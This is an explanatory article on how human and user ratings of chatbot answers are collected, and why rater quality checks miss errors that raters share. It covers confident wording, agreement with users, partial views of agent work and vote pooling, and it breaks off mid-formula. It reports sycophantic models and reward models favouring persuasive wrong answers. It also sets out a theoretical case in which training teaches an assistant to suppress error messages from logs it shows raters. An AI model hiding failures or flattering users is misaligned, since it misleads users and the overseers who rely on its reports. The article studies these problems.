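# Whether Quality Controls on Human Raters Catch Systematic Errors in AI Feedback

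## How ratings of AI answers are collected and used

In the AI industry, human feedback means people's judgements of the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The companies that build these models pay contractors and specialists to read and rate answers, and they also collect clicks from ordinary users. They use the ratings to measure whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, and to train models towards answers that people rate highly. Anyone who makes such a judgement, paid or unpaid, is a rater, though research papers often use the word "annotator".

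Companies check for raters' mistakes by slipping questions with known answers into the work, comparing raters with one another, and having reviewers or experts reread a sample. These quality controls should work well against raters who are careless or dishonest. They should work less well when most raters make the same mistake for the same reason, because a rater who errs along with everyone else does not stand out. Whether quality controls catch shared errors, and how missed errors affect a model, depends on how people produce the ratings and how companies use them.

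### The rating task

In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal published an investigation in the Guardian into the people who rate Google's AI products. Casilli (2025) reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company that supplies Google with raters. One of them had worked on Gemini and on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results. Her screen showed a prompt, either from a real user or synthetic, and two sample answers. She chose the answer that better fitted the project's guidelines and marked any breaches of them. She also judged factuality, meaning whether the answer was true, and groundedness, meaning whether it cited accurate sources. Another rater said she had to read and fact-check answers of about 500 words, sometimes more, against a timer.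 Occasionally the task was instead to stump the model.

A preference comparison is a rating in which someone picks the better of two answers. Companies could instead ask people to write the ideal answer, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that this costs too much at scale and demands too much of people, who are often better at choosing than at writing. More fundamentally, nobody knows how to express what people want from an answer as a precise formula, so preference data serves as a proxy for it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

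A comparison records which answer the rater picked, but not why, or whether either answer was good. Even when both answers are wrong, one is recorded as better. The separate marks for factuality and sourcing supply some of the missing information on projects that collect them.

### Who rates, and what they can see

GlobalLogic divides its contractors into generalist raters, whose pay starts at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21 and include small groups with specialised knowledge. Workers told Bansal that most of the early recruits had been teachers, and that the others included some writers and a few physics PhDs. Contractors see little beyond the prompt, the answers and the guidelines. The woman who described the task said that she and her colleagues had no idea how or why Google used their work.

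Domain experts typically see the same screen as other raters but bring more knowledge to it. That knowledge helps only if the task falls in their field, and often it does not. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

Users also rate answers by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two responses and asks which they prefer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI uses these choices in later training. Users know why they asked and what they did with the answer, which contractors can't know. But users have no guidelines, usually see only one answer, and often asked because they didn't know the answer themselves. So although a user's thumbs up is good evidence that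 the answer pleased them, it is rather poor evidence that the answer was correct.

The best-documented current example of contractor rating is OpenAI's Project Lily. Drawing on leaked internal documents, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer first summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven. OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and less sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. It also wants ChatGPT to stop writing as if it had personal experiences. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans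 to improve responses* gives the example that ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

Lily reviewers see more context than the GlobalLogic raters described. They don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that this summary sometimes shows past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter that removes personal details, but concedes that the filter misses some. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who turn on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people may read some saved chats.

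Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's reviewers do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team probably does. If that account is right, a false answer in a restrained and helpful tone could earn a six from a reviewer who followed the instructions exactly. Checking the reviewer's compliance with the guidelines would not reveal any problem.

### A wrong answer, and two kinds of error

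In a hypothetical case, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A says that ibuprofen is fine at the usual dose and gives a neat schedule. Answer B correctly warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests that he ask a pharmacist for an alternative. The rater, who is not a pharmacist, picks A and marks it as factually accurate.

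She may have picked A because she was tired and clicked the wrong button. That is a random error, which varies from rater to rater and tends to cancel out in pooled ratings. Or she may have picked A because it looked confident and complete, in which case other raters will probably make the same mistake. That is a systematic error, which pushes ratings in the same direction across raters or across answers of a certain kind.

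Suppose that answer A deserves a 2 on a seven-point scale. Five raters who make only random errors might give it 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, which average to 2.0. Now let the confident tone add three points to each rater's score. They give 4, 6, 5, 4 and 6, and the average is 5.0. In symbols, rater *i* gives the score

$$x_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the score the answer deserves, $b$ is the error that all the raters share and $e_i$ is the individual slip. If the slips are independent, average zero and typically measure about one point, then the average slip of 100 raters measures about a tenth of a point. The shared error $b$ is still three points, and would be with 10,000 raters.

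The raters also differ from one another by exactly the same amounts in both panels. Inter-rater agreement, which measures how often raters give the same judgement (often with a correction for agreement by chance), is therefore the same for the panel that is right on average and the panel that is badly wrong. A shared error can also be confined to one slice, meaning a subset of cases with something in common. For example, the same five people might share an error on questions about drug interactions but be reliable on recipes.

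A few raters acting in bad faith are a comparatively mild problem. The follow-up report *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and who doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. A simple calculation mostly supports the contractor's view. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would choose the better answer. If ten raters, drawn evenly from the hundred, choose at random instead, the better answer still gets about 77 votes. If those ten always pick the worse answer, it gets 72. An honest belief among raters that confident answers are correct could shift far more votes.

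### The measurement route

The company has several chances to stop the warfarin rating before using it. A test question (a task whose answer is known in advance) might show that this rater gets drug interactions wrong, provided that the test set covers them and the answer key is correct. A second rater might choose B for the same pair, and the disagreement would flag the case, but if the second rater also likes confident answers, nothing gets flagged. A pharmacist might audit the rating if it falls in the audited sample. The company might also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates model outputs, and look at cases where the judge and the human differ. On some OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors according to a document that Cox obtained, certain contractors only review other people's work, and part of their job is to spot people who hand the task to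 an AI.

If the rating passes these checks, it can go into an aggregated metric, which is one number computed from many ratings, such as a win rate (how often raters prefer the new model to the old) or the share of acceptable answers. Google has long used ratings this way in search. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes more than 10,000 raters who compared results from the current search engine with results from a proposed change, over a few hundred queries at a time. It says Google used the ratings in aggregate to measure quality and never to rank individual pages. Google now describes the work of its AI raters in much the same terms. In a set of 1,000 rated answers, the warfarin mistake changes the share of acceptable answers by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who computed the metric for drug questions alone would be more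 likely to notice the mistake, at least if the ratings for those questions were sound.

An A/B test usually comes next: some users get the new version, and the company compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. Sullivan counts more than 17,000 such live experiments on Google Search in 2019, and about 3,600 launched changes. For chatbots, the newsletter Interconnects lists the checks that OpenAI described in 2025: offline evaluations, spot checks and expert testing, safety evaluations, and A/B tests that look at engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that favourable A/B tests helped persuade OpenAI to release a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which it soon pulled for sycophancy. An A/B test is a weak safeguard against the warfarin answer, because the man got a clear reply and may well click thumbs up, and the test will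 have no record of it if he bleeds a week later.

### The training route

The same rating can also help train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contract labellers rated answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings, then used its scores to guide the language model's training. The original labellers and a second group evaluated the finished models, so the project used ratings for both training and evaluation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) still describes human preference data as one straightforward way to train a reward model.

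The usual formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices that raters made. Suppose that, over many questions like the warfarin one, raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time and slip at random otherwise. The fitted gap is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points in favour of the correct answer. With more slips the gap shrinks, but its sign stays right so long as the correct answer wins more than half the time. If the confident tone wins over 70% of raters, the gap is about 0.85 points in favour of the wrong answer. More ratings of the same kind only pin that figure down more precisely.

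In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it also applies any mistake it has learned to all of them. If it has learned to favour confident dosing advice, for example, it will do so in answers that no human rater will ever see. User feedback can enter training with even less checking. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* acknowledges that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

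Engineers can also give the reward model pairs in which they know the better answer and see which one it scores higher, and they can question the trained model about drug interactions before release. Both checks happen after the ratings have been used in training, and they require someone who knows the right answer.

### Where no answer key exists

A pharmacist can look up the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen in a reference that is independent of the raters. An error shared by all the raters can be detected only with such an independent source. In the five-rater example, no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the average of 5.0 was deserved or three points too high.

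Even when raters' answers can be checked against an answer key, people wrote that key. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn social scientists that even carefully built "gold-standard" labels may contain errors, and that imperfect labels can bias later analysis even when accuracy appears high. They are writing about research data, but the point also applies to ratings of chatbots. If whoever wrote a test question made the same mistake as the raters, the raters who make it will be marked correct.

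Raters have no reference to check for much of what people ask chatbots. They may have to judge whether advice to leave a job was good, whether a summary of a family quarrel is fair, or whether a reply encouraged the user or flattered him. Fang and colleagues say of hate speech that annotators will inevitably disagree on highly subjective tasks. A researcher who thinks most raters are wrong about flattery can offer only another opinion. A company can treat its written guidelines as the standard, but then it measures only whether raters follow them, and a Lily contractor told Cox that the guidelines change frequently and have at times contradicted one another. Researchers can count shared errors directly only where somebody can check the answer independently. Elsewhere they have to infer such errors from experts who took more time, users who changed their minds, or harm discovered after release.

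## Errors that many raters make together

Raters can make the same error because something in the answer misleads all of them, or because they all work under conditions that keep them from noticing the mistake. In the warfarin case, the answer's confident tone misled the raters.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some requests included a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and others an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group rated each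 answer's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style requested | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
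| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. They marked more than half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. They checked only 300 examples across five styles, including simple and complex language, which leaves about 60 per style. The difference between the 12.5% and 24.6% error rates could therefore be partly due to chance. It could also arise because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But chance is unlikely to explain why the crowd saw errors in one in 45 assertive answers when the researchers saw them in one in four.

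The crowd also missed most of the errors in answers with no special tone. When raters only have to say whether an error is present, a rater who skips the checking will overlook real errors but won't invent a similar number of false ones, so these mistakes don't cancel out as those on the seven-point scale did. Raters were more lenient towards assertive answers, so a model could get higher ratings by sounding surer without being right more often. If they were equally lenient towards every answer, a company could still tell which of two models was better.

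The usual quality controls looked fine. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and the workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. Agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. This was the lowest figure for any type of error, but Hosking and colleagues still count it as good. The workers' pay may be more informative than these checks. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair, and few can have looked much up.

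Factual errors also had rather little effect on the quality scores. In a regression of the scores on ten types of error, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. By those weights, a model that declines to answer when it lacks the facts scores lower than one that guesses wrong. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), though the authors point out that people may like assertive answers or that good answers may strike them as assertive.

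Complex language did not mislead the crowd in the same way. They marked 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones as factually wrong. The authors also found fewer errors in the complex answers (18.6% against 25.0%), so the crowd was at least right about which group had fewer errors.

Raters scored longer answers higher, until the answers became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Length and chattiness may explain this, but a long answer may also be more useful, and neither study cleanly separates these explanations.

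These models all date from 2023, and they made factual mistakes in about a fifth of fairly simple tasks. Current models probably make fewer, so the percentages are out of date. But there is little reason to think that readers have become less inclined to trust a confident tone, and raters who rarely see errors may even stop looking for them.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 preference comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from the features:

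$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters in general reward that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into a contribution from each feature.

The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the human choice, although not always the best. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

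Sharma and colleagues tested whether crowd workers prefer a correct answer to a persuasive wrong one. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each prompt, five workers without internet access compared a correct answer that explained the user's mistake with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The workers usually chose the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Those who picked the wrong answer did so because it persuaded them, much as an assertive answer might. It was not flattering them, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

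The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the answer endorsing the misconception above the explained correction 45% of the time. Over the whole set, it scored the endorsing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correct answer evidently also has to be persuasive to score well. The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about three-quarters of the selected answers were still sycophantic, whereas a scorer that always favoured the truth would have left about a quarter.

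Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes this into account in its analysis of three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement in human preference data therefore depends on the subject, whether the user's claim is valid, and how the raters were working.

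Users who rate answers to their own questions have more reason to enjoy agreement than contractors do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being the narrator of a personal dispute in which most people on a Reddit forum thought the narrator was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm users about as often as commercial models do, or not to.

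In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher on average, trusted the model more and were more willing to return to it. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the comparison group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair matters. In the Reddit cases, the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, and people gave the higher ratings to the answers that contradicted it. The participants' own conflicts have no such standard, and some participants may have been in the right. But the experimenters assigned the chatbots at random, so that can't explain the difference in ratings between the groups.

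More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 398 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. About half the participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the version with no special instructions.

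The ordinary model was already fairly agreeable. In a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version answered 81.9% of questions correctly, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. An A/B test based on user satisfaction would therefore have favoured the ordinary model over the accuracy-first version, which resisted pressure much better. It might also have shown no difference between the ordinary model and the most sycophantic version, which gave in almost every time. However, the participants were discussing opinions or emails, not choosing between true and false answers. The accuracy-first version may just have been tiresome in those conversations, and it made the final emails no better or worse.

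*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) offers evidence that raters give flattery lower ratings once they notice it. Participants read answers about personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for the sycophantic ones, which participants recognised as more sycophantic. This fall does not match Naveed and Fain's result, perhaps because their participants talked to the chatbot themselves instead of reading prepared answers. If the peak at mild affirmation is real, a company that follows its ratings would end up with a model that never gushes but takes the user's side a little too often, which would be harder to spot than crude flattery.

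### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful, unbiased raters can still make errors when they see only part of what the model did. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but usually not the pages behind it. Someone who asks it to install software may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters have this partial view.

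In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, a further piece of software. Suppose the attempt works half the time. The assistant can stop, try normally, or try with an addition to the command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log does not mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. With the values their paper assigns, and a one-point penalty for hiding an error, the outcomes have these values:

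| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error logged | Failure | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | Nothing about CUDA | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | Nothing about CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The rater can't tell the two cases apart, so they value both at −2, the average of −5 and 1. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 points on average, and the rater values it correctly. An attempt with hidden errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 points, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF pushes the model towards whatever the raters value most, so it will teach the model to hide its errors.

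The result depends on how suspicious the rater is. If $p_H$ is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent, and $r$ is the penalty for hiding, then hiding errors pays whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With a penalty of one point, honest logging does better only if the rater is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that a silent log hides a failure. Few people would be that suspicious of an assistant that had not yet given them reason to be.

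Extreme suspicion also causes problems. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at −4.4, while an honest attempt averages −2.5. The training would then teach the assistant to try an installation that will probably fail, in order to leave a record the rater can read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the model sacrifices real value to make a better impression.

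Adding raters would not help in either case, since all of them would read the same log and make the same guess. The paper's formal result already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. The company also can't easily correct for the guess afterwards. When the researchers gave the training algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs, the algorithm found the best policy in three of the four cases they tried, but it still learned to hide errors in the case worked through above.

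All of this is theory and simulation. Lang and colleagues did not measure how often a silent log misleads real raters, who may ask for more information or know from long experience that software can fail without reporting an error. But the argument applies whenever different behaviour can look the same to the rater, which will be common when a model takes dozens of steps and the rater sees only a summary. It also applies, loosely, to a rater who could see everything but has no time to read it.

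### Expertise and time

Until December 2024, the GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini for Google could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, quotes the instruction that replaced this rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip harmful content that required special consent forms, and prompts that lacked important information. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better able to do it.

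Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only to judge what they understood. That defence is reasonable if whoever compiles the ratings uses the raters' notes, so that a teacher's guess about drug interactions doesn't count as a verdict on the facts, and if raters can judge an answer's style and content without letting one judgement affect the other.

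Raters seem to find it hard to judge one quality of an answer separately from the others. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different question, the workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also wrongly marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. Raters who don't know a field all have the same evidence to rely on, which is little more than how the answer reads.

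Workers have described the effects of the rule. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprinted, a specialist rater said he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. Shortly before the interview, he had been asked to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he said he had "no knowledge". Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week's training in the job, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She was editing rather than rating, but she also lacked the knowledge the task required.

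The same workers complained about time. One GlobalLogic rater said her timer shrank from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. Reading two answers of about 500 words each once at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, leaving eleven to check every claim in both and write up the result. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had ten minutes per task. Jackson-Artis said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then asked why she was so slow, and two months later told her to "just get the numbers done".

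In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for their tasks said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A trade union co-produced the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it. The Guardian's interviewees may not be typical either.

These accounts are testimony about working conditions, and nobody in them measured how many ratings were wrong. A company could find out fairly easily by having raters judge the same answers with a randomly assigned limit of 15 or 30 minutes, then comparing their ratings with a careful expert check. There is good reason to expect time pressure to bias ratings in one direction. A hurried rater can still see whether an answer is tidy, polite and complete, so she gives up the search for mistakes. Answers with hidden errors would benefit most, and every rater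 with the same time limit would tend to favor them.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who lacks time or expertise can paste the task into a chatbot. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox in September 2026 that this happens often. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is almost the only thing that gets a contractor removed quickly. Another, who did not enjoy the job and felt they needed "a little boost", admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

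Raters who consult the same chatbot can lose the independence that makes a second opinion useful. Suppose that two raters each misjudge one answer in five, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong about the same answer one time in 25. Now suppose that both copy the verdict of the same chatbot, which also misjudges one answer in five and gives each of them the same verdict. Both will then be wrong one time in five, and they will never disagree. The company will have recorded one machine judgement twice while believing it has two human judgements. If the chatbot belongs to the same family as the model under review, it may also make the same errors as that model, and the model's false claims could then be recorded as approved by humans.

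The rules forbid all this. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, contractors who review other people's work may not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not run AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the document describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as frequent dashes, and suspiciously fast work. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell suspects what raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

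Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for this kind of work. Mercor told him that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It also said that it immediately removes experts from a project when it confirms they have used AI for a task.

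Dismissals show that the reviewers catch some people, but not what share. Most of the signs they look for are in written comments, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks that answer leaves no prose to examine. Waiting a few minutes before clicking also keeps the contractor from looking too fast. Cox's sources describe AI use as common but give no rate, and no one has published a comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted ratings from these projects. AI use could sometimes improve a rating. On the warfarin question, a rater who secretly asked a good chatbot might well have learned about the bleeding risk and chosen the right answer. But the company would still be wrong to count her rating as an independent human check on a machine.

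## Combining several ratings of one answer

When a company combines several ratings of one answer into a single score or label, each extra rating helps less the more the raters' mistakes overlap. Two raters who copy the same chatbot make identical mistakes, but most raters fall somewhere between that extreme and complete independence.

### Averaging

To see what averaging removes, it helps to add to the earlier formula for a rating an error that raters share on one answer but not on others. Rater *i* then gives answer *j* the score

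$$x_{ij} = t_j + b + c_j + e_{ij}$$

where $c_j$ is the added error and $t_j$, $b$ and $e_{ij}$ are, as before, the deserved score, the constant error and the individual slip. For example, $c_j$ might be +1 for a smoothly worded answer and −1 for a clumsily worded one, and average zero over many answers.

Let $s^2$ be the variance (the average squared size) of $c_j$ and $e_{ij}$ together, and let $r$ be the correlation between two raters' errors. The shared part then has variance $rs^2$ and the individual part has variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging K ratings leaves the shared part whole and divides the variance of the individual part by K, so the error variance of the average is

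$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the variance of the average is 1 for one rater, 0.53 for three, 0.37 for ten and 0.307 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.3, so a company that goes from ten raters to a hundred pays ten times as much for a small reduction in variance.

The constant error $b$ does not appear in the formula because variance measures spread around the raters' own average, not distance from the deserved score. The expected squared distance from the deserved score is $b^2$ plus the variance. In the warfarin example, $b$ was three points, which adds 9 regardless of the number of raters. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.37 therefore lowers the total only from 10 to 9.37.

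The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the same relationship as an effective number of independent raters:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3.

Measuring $r$ takes an answer key, since the ratings alone don't reveal a shared mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had such keys and applied Kish's formula to nine language models from seven developers. Newer models have since overtaken most of the nine. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. On 1,000 preference comparisons from RewardBench, a test set in which the better answer is known, they were equivalent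 to 2.0.

Kohli's rough estimate for people is higher, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones in the three sentence-judgement datasets. However, the correct answer in those datasets was the majority verdict of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The human figure therefore reflects only the mistakes that a minority makes.

### Majority vote

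When raters choose between labels instead of giving scores, the simplest way to pool their choices is a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and vote independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger panel. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is right 78.4% of the time.

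The same arithmetic works against the panel on a deceptive answer, where each rater is more likely to be wrong than right:

| Independent raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The raters in the last column judge the answer independently. Each is more likely than not to be misled by it, so a vote among them is almost certain to be wrong.

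A company that looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss that pooling ratings can make them less accurate on deceptive answers. If one answer in ten is deceptive, going from a single rater to a panel of five raises overall accuracy from 67% to 78% but lowers accuracy on the deceptive answers from 40% to 32%.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) found that a majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual voters. Art professionals, most of them gallery managers, estimated the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards a low price. That is sensible for one person, but the vote counted the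 same background knowledge once for every member of the panel.

Crowd workers who check facts may be in a worse position than the art professionals. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the workers marked errors in assertive answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. If three workers judge independently and each catches one such error in ten, a majority will catch it about 3% of the time. Flagging the answer if any one of the three marks an error would catch 27% of these errors, but it would also produce more false alarms.

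Real panels are also less accurate than they would be if their members made errors independently. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with a prediction of about 94% that already allowed for some items being harder than others.

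One good rater can therefore beat a panel. On RewardBench, Kohli's best single model chose the better answer 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the panel. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences between answers that contain advertising. One small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences did better than a majority vote of eight language models. But a company can follow its best rater only if it knows who that is, and finding out normally requires an answer key.

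### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may take down the same history differently and nobody knows the true response. Applied to ratings of AI answers, the method has four steps:

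1. Guess the true label of every answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and count each rater's errors, separately for each label.
3. Work out new probabilities for the labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of answers whose true label is *k*, and $\theta_i(y \mid k)$ is how often rater *i* gives the label *y* when the truth is *k*, then

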